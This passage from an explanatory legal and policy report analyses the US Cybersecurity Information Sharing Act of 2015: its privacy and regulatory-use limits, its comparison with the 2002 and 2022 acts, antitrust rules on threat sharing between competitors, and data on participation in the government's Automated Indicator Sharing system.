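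IC OIG's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2019) provided somewhat stronger evidence. Officials again said they had received no unrelated personal information, and this time auditors found none in their own testing. But the NSA had not loaded data from the automated feed into its databases in 2016, and its systems could not take the data in during 2017 and 2018. By 2023 and 2024 it was receiving indicators from the feed, so the earlier reviews provide little evidence about the NSA, the recipient that worried critics most.

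The 2025 review, covering those two years, again found no known harm to privacy, but it relied largely on officials' statements. The act directs the inspectors to assess unrelated personal information that companies have sent to the government. On this point, IC OIG reported only that officials said their departments had not shared such information, which leaves open whether they had received any from companies.

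A clean record is plausible because the automated system accepts only standard fields, and most indicators are addresses and file fingerprints. But Homeland Security received more than ten million indicators and defensive measures through the system in 2024 alone. If nobody sent a notice about a mistake, that may also be because few people were looking for mistakes.

The reviews contain even less information about prosecutions. Congress told the inspectors to report how many times the government had used shared information to prosecute a listed crime. The Justice Department does not keep count, and said it could not attribute a case to the act because evidence comes from many sources. In the 2025 review, senior prosecutors who oversee computer intrusion cases generally could not recall any in which shared information had served as evidence. But an indicator can help investigators without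 appearing in court, and those prosecutors would not necessarily know about cases involving espionage or threats to children. The reviews are therefore too weak to establish whether the act has become a surveillance channel.

### Can a regulator use it against the sender?

The act's second use restriction addresses companies' fear of regulators. No federal, state, tribal or local government may use a shared indicator or defensive measure to regulate a company's "lawful activities", or anything the company does under mandatory standards. The ban expressly covers enforcement actions. If the bank's description of the phishing trick shows that its one-time codes were easy to steal, a regulator may not use that description to fine the bank.

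A regulator might argue that a company that broke a security rule was not acting lawfully, so the ban does not apply. The company could answer that enforcing regulations is not on the list of permitted uses. The regulator might then say that making a company fix its security is a cybersecurity purpose, which is on the list. The company has the better argument, since the ban would prevent very little under the regulator's reading, but the text does not rule that reading out.

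The ban protects any company, including one that somebody else reports. If a tip like the one about LabMD's patient files counted as an indicator under the act today, LabMD could invoke the ban. The FTC could still claim that LabMD's security was unlawful, or investigate using facts it had gathered itself.

As an exception, an agency with specific authority over cybersecurity may let shared indicators "inform the development or implementation" of regulations for computer systems. If dozens of water utilities reported that attackers got in through the same remote-access program, an agency with that authority could require every utility to secure the program. It could later penalize those that did not, including utilities that had sent the warnings, but it would need separate evidence of each violation. The word "implementation" makes the exception less clear, because an agency might argue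 that choosing which companies to inspect is part of implementing a rule.

The exception is reasonable policy, because sharing would lose much of its value if the government learned of a widespread weakness and could not act on it. But it means a company that reports attacks may help bring about rules it does not want.

This ban covers sharing with any federal agency, while the bar on lawsuits is narrower. In the 2019 review, the Energy Department reported that the two provisions "appear contradictory". Both can apply as written because they deal with different risks, but a company's lawyer may be as unsure of that as the department was. For the 2025 review, the Justice Department said that some companies still expected cooperation with law enforcement to have regulatory consequences.

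### The same facts from another source

The act protects the information that a company shares under it, but does not make the underlying facts secret. A regulator or a customer with a lawsuit can still seek those facts from the bank's own server logs, emails and staff.

A regulator with subpoena power can demand the logs, because section 1504 still allows legally compelled participation in federal investigations. Under U.S. Code section 1507, the government may also use a lawful disclosure made outside the act, even if it duplicates information shared under the act. If a company describes an attack in both an indicator and a compulsory report, the act therefore protects only the indicator. Compulsory disclosures include the bank's notice to its federal regulator of a serious incident and the notices that state laws require companies to send to people whose personal data has been stolen.

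Customers who sue the bank can obtain its records through civil discovery, in which each side demands relevant documents from the other. CISA 2015 keeps a customer from getting the bank's warning through a public-records request, but the customer can request the bank's copy in discovery and try to use it as evidence. Attorney-client privilege may protect what the bank told its lawyers, but it does not protect the facts of the break-in.

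The act has two smaller gaps. It does not prevent the government from showing an indicator to the defense when the law requires it in a prosecution of the attackers. It also does not restrict whistleblower disclosures that other laws protect.

This is partly deliberate, because a company that could make evidence secret by sending it to the government could easily escape responsibility for poor security. The drawback is that opponents can still learn from an honest report that there is something to look for.

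### The acts of 2002 and 2022

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers much more than cyber threat indicators. A company can submit, for example, an assessment of a power plant's weaknesses or an account of how an outage happened, as long as the information concerns the security of critical infrastructure and is not normally public. The company must submit the information voluntarily and include a statement that it expects the act's protection. The cybersecurity agency now runs the program.

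The 2002 act exempts these submissions from public-records laws and the rules on *ex parte* contacts, and it preserves privilege. If a company sends a submission in good faith, neither the government nor a private party may use it directly in a civil action without the company's written consent. The word "directly" leaves some doubt about evidence found by following a lead in the submission. The act does not protect facts that someone obtains independently. Officials may use a submission to investigate any crime, so the act gives less protection from prosecutors than CISA 2015 does. An official who knowingly leaks a submission can go to prison for up to a year.

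The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies to report cyber incidents and limits how the government may use the reports. It borrows most of section 1504(d), including the disclosure exemption, the rule on privilege and nearly the same list of permitted uses. It also gives more protection in lawsuits than CISA 2015 does. Nobody may obtain a report through discovery or use it as evidence in a court or before a regulator, and the same applies to drafts and other records that a company created solely to prepare the report. The protection does not cover server logs and other ordinary business records.

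The 2022 act bars government bodies from penalizing a company with information they obtained solely through a report to the cybersecurity agency. The ban does not apply to a body that lets companies meet its own reporting rules with the same report, so a company that saves work by filing one report for two authorities may lose this protection. A company that fails to report may be worse off, because the cybersecurity agency can subpoena it and pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors, who may use them against it.

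| | CISA 2015 | 2002 act | 2022 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it protect? | Indicators and defensive measures | Voluntary submissions about the security of critical infrastructure | Incident and ransom-payment reports, plus records made solely to prepare them |
| Are they exempt from public-records laws? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does sending them preserve privilege? | Yes, when sent to the federal government | Yes | Yes |
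| Which crimes may the government investigate with them? | Listed crimes | Any crime | Listed crimes and those arising from the reported incident |
| May regulators use them against the company? | Not against its lawful activities | No separate ban, but the limits on permitted purposes and civil actions restrict it | Generally not, if the report is the only source |
| May a private plaintiff use them as evidence? | The act does not prevent it | Not directly, without the sender's consent | No |
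| Does it protect the company's ordinary records? | No | No | No |

The 2022 act offers the best protection against private lawsuits because it covers the whole report. Under CISA 2015, a company has to check whether each fact in its message counts as an indicator. Neither the 2002 act nor the 2022 act has an expiry date, so both would stay in force if CISA 2015 lapsed after December 11.

Companies do not yet have to report under the 2022 act, because its requirements depend on a rule the cybersecurity agency has not finished. The agency proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Many comments on the proposal asked for a narrower scope and a better fit with other federal reporting rules. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026,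 and was still pending on November 10. The government did not appear to have published it by early December.

The draft's text is secret, and it is unclear how much the agency changed in response to the comments, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). Once the rule takes effect, companies it covers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to the cybersecurity agency. A company that reports voluntarily can ask for protection under the program that Congress created in 2002.

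## When may competitors exchange threat information under US antitrust law?

US antitrust law restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors, but it has never been much of an obstacle to warnings about cyberattacks, such as a bank telling a rival about a phishing attack. The Justice Department accepted exchanges of technical information about attacks as early as 2000, and CISA 2015 exempts them from antitrust law for as long as the act is in force. The antitrust risk comes mostly from what else the companies discuss, such as prices, costs and plans.

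### How an exchange of information can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of information can violate it in two ways.

An exchange of information can be evidence of a separate agreement, such as one to fix prices. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal whether or not it did any harm, but price-fixers rarely put their agreement in writing. Similar prices alone are weak evidence, because rivals watch one another and may follow a price rise without having agreed to it. If the companies had also been phoning one another to share next month's prices, a court might infer an agreement.

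Exchanging information can also violate antitrust law by itself, even if nobody agreed on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes in the southeastern United States had asked one another what they last charged or quoted a particular customer. Each usually answered, expecting the same in return. The companies accounted for about 90% of the region's shipments, and buyers chose mainly on price because the boxes were much alike. The Supreme Court found that the exchange had kept prices close together and broke the law. A seller that knows its rival's last quote can undercut it slightly instead of guessing, which may lead it to bid much lower.

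The court was more cautious in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), which concerned plasterboard manufacturers that had called competitors to check the prices they were offering. It said that exchanges of price data do not always harm competition and can make a market more efficient, so judges have to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It still treated exchanges of current prices as the most suspect.

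Courts usually conduct this inquiry, called the rule of reason, in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the exchange harmed competition or was likely to. If the plaintiff succeeds, the companies must show that the exchange also benefited competition. The plaintiff can still win by proving that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

The Justice Department reads the law on information exchanges broadly. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, described the department's filings in two private lawsuits early this year. One suit accuses turkey producers of exchanging confidential price data through a service called Agri Stats, and the other concerns makers of frozen potato products and a service called PotatoTrack. The department took no position on who should win, but it argued that competitors may be acting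 together if they share information expecting each other to reciprocate, even through a third party. It also argued that averaged or historical data can harm competition, and that the law does not presume an information exchange to be reasonable.

Most threat-sharing groups depend on members contributing in the hope that others will too. A plaintiff could therefore probably prove that the members had an agreement, and the group's best defense would be that sharing the information does not weaken competition.

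Arguing that security matters more than competition would be a weaker defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the rule of reason concerns only effects on competition. A threat-sharing group can still argue that its exchange benefits competition by making products better or cheaper.

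### The statement of April 2014

On April 10, 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the FTC, explained how they would apply these principles to cyber threat information in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They wrote it because lawyers had been warning companies that sharing with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies concluded that sharing incident reports, indicators, threat signatures and alerts was "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition", given the purpose of the sharing, the nature of the information and its likely effect. They added that safeguards could reduce the risk further.

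The agencies thought that companies virtually always share threat information to protect networks and deter attacks, and they would take that "valuable purpose" into account unless the sharing was part of a conspiracy. This is the weakest part of their reasoning if it means that a good purpose can excuse a loss of competition. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), writing about agreements between AI companies, objected that the *Professional Engineers* case arguably rules out such a trade-off. However, the agencies' conclusion does not depend on that trade-off. A company's purpose can also help predict the effect of an exchange, since people who want to stop an attack have little reason to discuss prices.

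The kind of information matters more. The agencies contrasted technical details, such as a signature that identifies malicious software or the address an attack comes from, with current and future prices, output and business plans. They also considered how detailed the information was and the context in which companies shared it.

To judge an exchange's likely effect, the agencies compare competition with and without it. They ask whether the exchange would make the companies more able or willing to raise prices, or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation. Knowing a malicious address does not help a bank predict the interest rate its rival will offer next month. The agencies therefore thought harm to competition unlikely "in the abstract", but they called the analysis "intensely fact-driven".

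The facts of a sharing arrangement could matter more when its members sell security. A bank loses little by giving away an attack signature, but a security firm may win customers because it detects attacks that its competitors miss. If every firm had to share its discoveries immediately, each might spend less on research. The agencies could consider this effect because their test covers quality and innovation as well as price, but their statement does not discuss it. Security firms that share information could reduce the problem by letting each member decide what to contribute.

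The agencies warned that antitrust issues could arise if companies used a sharing arrangement as a cover for fixing prices or dividing markets. They did not prescribe particular safeguards, but noted that many companies already had compliance programs to stop staff from sharing competitively sensitive information.

Bill Baer, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was less guarded when he presented the statement to reporters. "This is an antitrust no-brainer," he said in *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*, adding that companies were "okay" as long as they did not discuss competitive information such as pricing and output.

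Law firms disagreed about how much the statement would help. Crowell & Moring told clients in *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014) that the statement gave critical infrastructure industries the clarity they needed. Venable thought it might ease some concerns without leading to substantially more sharing.

### What the Justice Department approved in two letters

The 2014 statement drew on a business review letter. In these letters, the Justice Department tells a company or group whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC offers similar advice in advisory opinions. The letters show more clearly what a properly designed exchange looks like, because each concerns a real proposal.

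The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit whose members come from the power industry, wanted energy companies to exchange two kinds of information. The first was good practice, such as how to test defenses and restore service after a successful attack. The second was a product-by-product account of weaknesses in the equipment and computer systems that members used, including test results and possible fixes. EPRI said the program might later include reports of attacks as they happened.

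The second kind of information was more sensitive because it could hurt the companies that made the equipment. If a dozen utilities agreed to stop buying one manufacturer's control system, the manufacturer could accuse them of a boycott. EPRI therefore planned to invite manufacturers to take part and address problems with their own products. It also promised the following safeguards:

- Any company directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms.
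- All the information would relate directly to physical security or cybersecurity.
- Nobody would discuss specific equipment prices, or any company's own prices, capacity or future plans.
- Suppliers would not use the program to discuss or negotiate with one another about any participant.
- Neither EPRI nor any participant would recommend for or against a particular supplier's products.
- Each company would make its own purchasing decisions.

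The Department of Justice (2000) replied that, with those limits, the exchange did not appear likely to restrict competition in any energy market. It said the exchange might even help competition if it lowered the cost of security and consumers benefited. That reasoning fits the *Professional Engineers* case better than an appeal to national security would, because it treats cheaper security as an economic benefit. The department said it was "not presently inclined" to sue but reserved the right to do so if the program proved anticompetitive in practice.

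In two letters from 1998, the department had applied similar reasoning to the year 2000 computer problem. It accepted exchanges about ways to fix the problem, but told the National Association of Manufacturers that it would be concerned if companies used the repair program as a pretext to exchange prices, agree not to compete for particular business or shut out certain suppliers.

The Justice Department applied the 2014 statement to a specific proposal within six months. CyberPoint, a security company, planned a platform called TruSTAR where members from different industries would report attacks and work on solutions. The reports would identify current attackers and their targets, describe the context and suggest fixes. Members could submit and discuss reports anonymously, but first had to agree not to share competitively sensitive information. The department's letter of October 2, 2014,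 was its first business review letter after the statement, according to the National Law Review. The Department of Justice (2014) said it would not challenge the platform, which it thought unlikely to help members coordinate prices or other competitive decisions. It again reserved the right to change its mind.

Anonymity offers some protection for competition because a rival cannot easily use a report to find out which company is in trouble and approach its customers. But an anonymous message that a large supplier will raise its prices next month could affect competition, so the members' promise still mattered.

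A company can copy the safeguards in these letters without requesting its own letter, but each letter applies only to the plan that the applicant described. If EPRI's members had started comparing their bids for equipment, the letter would not have covered that. Requesting a letter also attracts attention, because the department publishes both the request and its answer, though it may withhold some of the supporting material if the applicant asks.

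### What Congress added in 2015

CISA 2015 went further than the agencies had by changing the law. Under its antitrust exemption, 6 U.S.C. § 1503(e), private entities do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes under the act. Lawfare has since mentioned the exemption as a possible model for cooperation on AI safety.

The exemption also covers "assistance" in preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. A bank could lend a rival its engineers to remove an intruder, or help it test a repair. The exemption is wider than the bar on lawsuits in section 1505, which protects the sharing of indicators and defensive measures but does not mention assistance. A company that shares an indicator can therefore defend against an antitrust suit under both provisions, while one that lends engineers can use only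 the exemption.

The act defines antitrust law to include the main federal statutes and the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition. It includes state antitrust laws only if they are consistent with the federal ones, so the exemption may not cover a stricter state law. However, section 1507 separately overrides state laws that restrict activities the act authorizes, which should protect the sharing of indicators and defensive measures. Protection for assistance is less certain because the act's general permission to share does not mention it.

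Section 1507(e) limits the exemption by providing that the act does not permit price-fixing, dividing a market between competitors, monopolizing, boycotting, or exchanging price or cost information, customer lists or information about future competitive planning. Companies that do any of these things have to defend themselves under ordinary antitrust law, which does not prohibit all of them outright. Price-fixing is illegal in itself, but a court would normally judge an exchange of cost data under the rule of reason.

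Some of these exclusions may overlap with legitimate warnings, and the act gives no guidance on how to separate them. For example, a cyber threat indicator can describe the harm an incident caused, which the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice think may include the cost of repairs. That figure might be "cost information", though Congress was probably concerned with costs that affect a company's prices, since the exclusion appears among other competitive subjects. A competitor could learn little about those costs from a one-off repair bill. A careful company can still leave out the figure, unless the recipient needs it to judge how serious the attack was.

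A similar question arises when a security firm tells others which of its clients attackers have hit. The names may help the clients' partners protect themselves, but a long enough list resembles a customer list. The firm could contact those partners directly instead of sending the whole list to its competitors.

Boycotts are harder to avoid because a warning about a dangerous product is supposed to influence buyers. Members of a sharing group may tell one another that a supplier's software has a serious flaw, and each may then decide to stop using it. But if they agree to drop the supplier, the exemption does not cover them. EPRI's ban on recommendations was a sensible way to keep members' decisions separate, but it also stopped the group from giving small companies advice they might have wanted.

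### Why companies wanted more than guidance

The 2014 statement is only guidance, so a judge may find it persuasive but does not have to follow it. Private parties can sue under antitrust law over injuries to their business or property, and state attorneys general can bring their own cases, both without the agencies' permission.

Guidance can also change after a company has relied on it. A private plaintiff generally has four years to bring an antitrust claim for damages, so an exchange that the agencies approve of today could still lead to a lawsuit after they withdraw their advice.

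An exemption applies no matter who sues, because Congress has declared that the conduct does not violate the law. It also remains in force if the agencies change their policy, but any new exchange after CISA 2015 expires would need to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

The exemption does not guarantee that a lawsuit will end quickly. If customers claim that a group of software companies used its monthly security call to discuss price increases, the companies can answer that they exchanged only threat indicators. But a judge may still let the customers demand emails and question witnesses if the complaint contains plausible evidence of a discussion about prices. The companies can more easily prove what happened if they have written agendas and a lawyer who stops discussions that stray from security.

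The companies must also meet the act's other conditions, because the exemption covers only exchanges "under" the act. A plaintiff could argue that a company lost the exemption by knowingly leaving an unrelated customer's name in an indicator, even though the name had nothing to do with competition. Even if that argument succeeded, the plaintiff would still have to show that the exchange harmed competition, which would be difficult if the companies had shared only a malicious address with a stray name attached.

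A competitor that a sharing group refused to admit would be a more plausible plaintiff than a customer who objected to the exchange of attack signatures. It could argue that its rivals had denied it information it needed to protect itself. Section 1503(f) helps the group because it provides that sharing an indicator with one company does not entitle any other company to similar information. But the excluded company might call the refusal a boycott, which the exemption does not cover. An open membership policy like EPRI's would avoid this dispute.

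For technical information, the exemption removes a risk that was already small. It most helps companies whose lawyers worry about the cost of any antitrust suit, even a weak one, and it makes a quick decision to share easier to defend.

### What the agencies have withdrawn since 2023

The agencies have since withdrawn much of the general guidance that companies relied on when they exchanged information, including two documents that the 2014 statement cited.

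The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) created antitrust "safety zones" for health care in 1993 and revised them in 1996. Hospitals and other providers could take part in surveys of prices and costs without expecting a challenge if a third party ran the survey and the data were more than three months old. At least five providers also had to contribute to each published figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it, and readers had to be unable to identify any provider's data. Companies in other industries adopted the same rules, and *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, noted that many had treated the zones as generally applicable. The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, and the FTC did so that July.

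In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. Those guidelines had explained how the agencies applied the rule of reason. Under them, the agencies presumed that a collaboration judged under that rule was lawful if the participants together had no more than 20% of each affected market. This presumption was of limited use to threat-sharing groups, which work best when an industry's large companies join.

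*Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* explains that the agencies withdrew the guidelines because courts had decided important cases since 2000 and because the guidelines did not address newer technologies such as artificial intelligence and pricing algorithms. The agencies also feared that the guidelines might create safe harbors that Congress had never enacted.

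The agencies made clear that the 2014 statement remained in effect. In a footnote, they stood by their view that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns", because such sharing has a valuable purpose and the information is very technical. The statement used the 2000 guidelines to explain its reasoning, so companies now have the conclusion without the general guidance behind it. This matters little when companies share only a malicious address, but it makes mixed exchanges harder to judge, such as when companies share attack data along with information about their spending.

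The agencies' attitude changed under the new administration. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the 2024 withdrawal as an FTC commissioner, later became chairman. On February 23, 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance on collaboration should cover, and named information and data sharing as a possible subject, along with joint licensing, pricing algorithms and cooperation over labor. Ferguson said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". Comments were due by April 24.

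In its comments, ITIF defended the old 20% presumption, arguing that collaborations between competitors are common and rarely cause concern. *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, from the American Action Forum, another think tank, urged the agencies to address modern information exchanges without being so prescriptive that they discouraged useful ones. In separate comments, the American Action Forum said the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats highlighted the need for guidance. The department had accused Agri Stats of distributing sensitive information that helped meat producers raise prices and cut output.

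The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In mid-November, most of the antitrust experts the chamber consulted about AI companies opposed a new exemption, but many wanted guidance or business review letters. The agencies do not appear to have published replacement guidelines or withdrawn the 2014 statement by early December.

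| Source of protection | What it offered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health care safety zones, 1993 | Conditions for surveys of prices and costs, which other industries copied | Withdrawn in 2023 |
| Collaboration guidelines, 2000 | A general explanation of the rule of reason and a 20% market-share presumption | Withdrawn in 2024, with no replacement yet |
| EPRI letter, 2000 | No current intention to challenge one energy-industry program | The agencies endorsed its reasoning in 2014 |
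| Cybersecurity statement, 2014 | The agencies' view that properly designed threat sharing is lawful | Still in effect |
| CyberPoint letter, 2014 | No current intention to challenge the TruSTAR platform | Applies only to the platform as proposed |
| CISA 2015 exemption | A defense against public and private antitrust suits | In force until December 11, unless Congress extends it |

If the exemption lapses on December 11, the 2014 statement will be the most direct federal assurance that threat sharing does not violate antitrust law, but it still will not bind private plaintiffs.

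### Attack signatures, budgets and launch dates

Suppose three companies sell most of the payroll software that American businesses use. Attackers send one company's customers a fake update notice that installs a program to steal employees' bank details. That company sends its two rivals the program's fingerprint, the address of the attackers' server and a rule for detecting the fake notice.

The fingerprint and address are cyber threat indicators, and the rule is a defensive measure. The exemption covers the exchange if the companies meet the act's conditions, even though they dominate the market. Without the exemption, a plaintiff would have to explain how the information could raise the price or lower the quality of payroll software. Its more obvious effect is to make the rivals' customers safer. The sender should still leave out any remark about which customers are threatening to leave.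 Its rivals do not need that information to block the program and could use it to compete for those customers.

Now suppose that the companies' security chiefs also meet every three months and tell one another next year's security budgets and the launch dates of new products. They may want to know whether they are spending enough, but a company that learns that both rivals plan to cut their security budgets can cut its own with less fear of losing customers. Buyers may then get a lower-quality product, with weaker security, for the same price. Similarly, a company that knows its rivals will launch no new product for nine months has less reason to hurry its own or to offer a discount.

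The budgets are cost information and the launch dates reveal future competitive planning, so section 1507(e) leaves both outside the exemption, even if the companies call the meeting a security meeting. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies would be in a poor position because there are only three of them and the information is current, detailed and about the future. If they also agreed to limit spending or delay their products, a court could find the agreement illegal without a full inquiry into its effects.

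The companies could get some of the same benefit more safely if a consultant surveyed many software firms and published their average security spending for the previous year. Before 2023, such a survey might have been designed to meet the safety-zone conditions, but now its organizers must judge the risk themselves. Averaging only the three payroll companies' figures would not be enough, because each company could multiply the average by three, subtract its own spending and learn what its two rivals had spent combined.

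The exemption should also cover sharing a planned repair date when doing so helps to mitigate a threat. For example, if all three products contain the same vulnerable component, the companies may need to release their repairs at the same time, because the first repair could show attackers how to exploit the other two. The companies should discuss only the repair and its timing, and leave out any new features they plan to release with it.

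## Have the protections made companies share more?

Nobody has measured how much more companies share because of CISA 2015, and the available figures are hard to interpret. While the act was in force, the number of organizations using the government's automated sharing system rose for four years and then fell by about two-thirds. When the act lapsed in 2025 and 2026, companies that already shared seem to have mostly kept sharing. The protections may matter more to companies that have not yet started sharing.

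### The government's own count

CISA 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a channel for receiving threat information, and in March 2016 the department launched Automated Indicator Sharing. To join, an organization signs an agreement and sets up a server that automatically exchanges indicators with the government's server. Participation is free and open to companies, industry sharing centers, state and local governments, federal agencies and foreign partners.

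The department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) audits the system. The figures below come from its *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), where "CISA" means the cybersecurity agency.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
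| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The largest swings in volume came from single participants. In 2022 a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped taking part over unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The act's bar on lawsuits cannot explain that decision, because it protects private entities.

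The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection, or about 4.4 million in each. Without it, the year's total would have been about 1.5 million.

Even the total of ten million is probably too high. It is the sum of three collections, so an indicator that appears in two of them counts twice. The platform added almost as many indicators to the public collection as to the federal one, which suggests that they were largely the same indicators. The number of different indicators in 2024 may have been closer to five million.

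The fall in participants is a separate problem. DHS OIG blamed the cybersecurity agency for doing too little to recruit and keep organizations. The agency began work on a new recruitment strategy in September 2024 but had not finished carrying it out a year later.

None of these explanations involves a change in the law. Companies had essentially the same legal protection in 2020 and 2023, but the number of participating organizations outside the federal government fell from 252 to 71. The protections were therefore not enough to keep organizations in the program, though participation might have been even lower without them.

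The early growth is equally hard to credit to the safe harbor, because the legal protections and the new system arrived at almost the same time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, states in *Implementation of CISA 2015* that organizations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share threat information. That overlooks the industry sharing centers, which had existed since the late 1990s, but it is more accurate for automated sharing with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, the department was building the system under older legal powers before Congress passed the act. Some of the organizations that joined in 2016 and 2017 might therefore have done so without new protection from lawsuits.

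### Why more indicators may not mean better warnings

The cybersecurity agency reported that sharing grew by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) could not confirm the figure. The agency had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 because it was short of staff, so employees had to ask a contractor to query the databases. When auditors tried to trace the numbers back to their source, they received incomplete and contradictory documents.

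Even an accurate count of shared indicators would be a poor measure of their value. If attackers rent a thousand internet addresses for a week, defenders get a thousand possible indicators, most of them useless once the attackers move on. One clear account of how the attackers got past a bank's one-time codes could protect far more people while adding little to the count.

The inspector general has made this complaint since the program's early years. In 2017 the office reported that the department had emphasized speed and volume over the context defenders needed. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) records more participants and indicators in 2017 and 2018 but little improvement in quality, partly because few participants contributed indicators of their own.

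The three federal agencies and five other participants interviewed for the 2022 audit generally said that most indicators came with too little context to act on. The public feed had also wrongly included items that were known to be harmless, and a company that blocks a harmless address may cut off its own customers or suppliers. The agency responded by improving a list of safe items that the system should never send out. In March 2022 it also launched an upgrade with more room for context and a score for how far the agency could corroborate each indicator.

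Officials later said that participants minded the volume of indicators less than the difficulty of finding ones relevant to their own industry. Some security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so a hospital has to choose those for the threats most likely to affect hospitals. If the data isn't labeled by industry, the hospital may ignore the feed.

Some evidence suggests that the sharing has helped. The 2022 audit reports that after the SolarWinds attack, the cybersecurity agency and a military cyber unit used information that organizations shared about the malware to analyze its variants and trace their origins. The private participants who gave feedback for the 2025 audit called the system useful. But only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached responded, and none were federal agencies. Participants who found the system useless had less reason to answer, and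 many had probably already left.

The cybersecurity agency closed a service that gave classified indicators and defensive measures to a small number of critical infrastructure companies. It shared 2,315 of them in 2023 and none in 2024. The agency decided that any assumed successes did not justify the cost of the technology and staff that classified indicators required.

### Sharing that the government does not see

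CISA 2015 also protects sharing outside the government's system. Companies can warn one another without telling the government, through an industry center, a private membership group, a paid subscription or a phone call between two security chiefs. A group of companies can also use the technology behind the government's system among themselves and leave it to their sharing center to pass anything on to the government.

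The number of participants in the government's system understates how many organizations it reaches, because a company can receive the indicators through a sharing center or a commercial security product without joining. The platform that joined in 2024 passed on data from many customers but counted as one participant. Some organizations that left after 2020 may have kept sharing through such intermediaries, while others may have stopped.

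Private groups could publish their own totals, but these would be hard to add up. If a center sends one malicious address to 200 members, it could count one indicator or 200 deliveries. If three security firms each send the center the same address, it could count that address three times. Security firms also sell threat information, so they have a commercial reason to advertise large numbers and keep the details private.

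The law firm Wiley wrote in *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* that organizations had increased their sharing over the act's ten years, often relying on its protections. The firm listed indictments, convictions, sanctions and prevented attacks among the benefits of sharing under the act. The increase is plausible, but the firm gave no figures, and companies would probably have shared more anyway as attacks became more frequent and damaging. The claim about convictions is also hard to check, because the Justice Department does not count such cases.

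### What else keeps companies from sharing

The survey mentioned earlier, in which half of security practitioners named potential liability as their main reason for not joining a sharing initiative, predates the act. It may also overstate the legal obstacle, since a security chief who lacks the staff to write up an attack may find it easier to blame legal risk.

Federal agencies have much less to fear than companies do from private lawsuits over shared indicators, yet many of them hold back too. The 2025 audit lists the reasons given by officials at the cybersecurity agency. Some agencies did not want to spend staff time preparing their information for outsiders, and some thought they had nothing new to contribute. Others wanted to share only within the government or their own sector. Many security products also did not fully support the standard format the system uses.

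Smaller companies face similar difficulties. In the 2022 audit, inspectors found that they could write and email a report but often lacked the people and tools to convert it to a machine-readable format. The act protects emailed indicators as well as automated ones, so the law is not the obstacle. A company with two security employees may still be unwilling to take either of them away from responding to an attack to write a warning for other companies.

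Fear for a company's reputation is harder for the law to reduce. The disclosure exemption prevents indicators from being released in response to public-records requests, and the government's system normally hides the sender's name. Neither prevents a leak, and customers may still guess who was attacked. Such fears were part of the reluctance Mandia described in 2021.

Free-riding would remain even if sharing carried no legal risk. Suppose a company would spend $5,000 in staff time to write up an attack, and its lawyers estimate the expected cost of lawsuits at $500. A hundred other companies would each save $1,000 if they received the warning. Together they would save $100,000, but the sender would pay $5,500 and receive nothing directly. A perfect safe harbor would remove the $500 legal cost, but the sender would still lose $5,000 by sharing.

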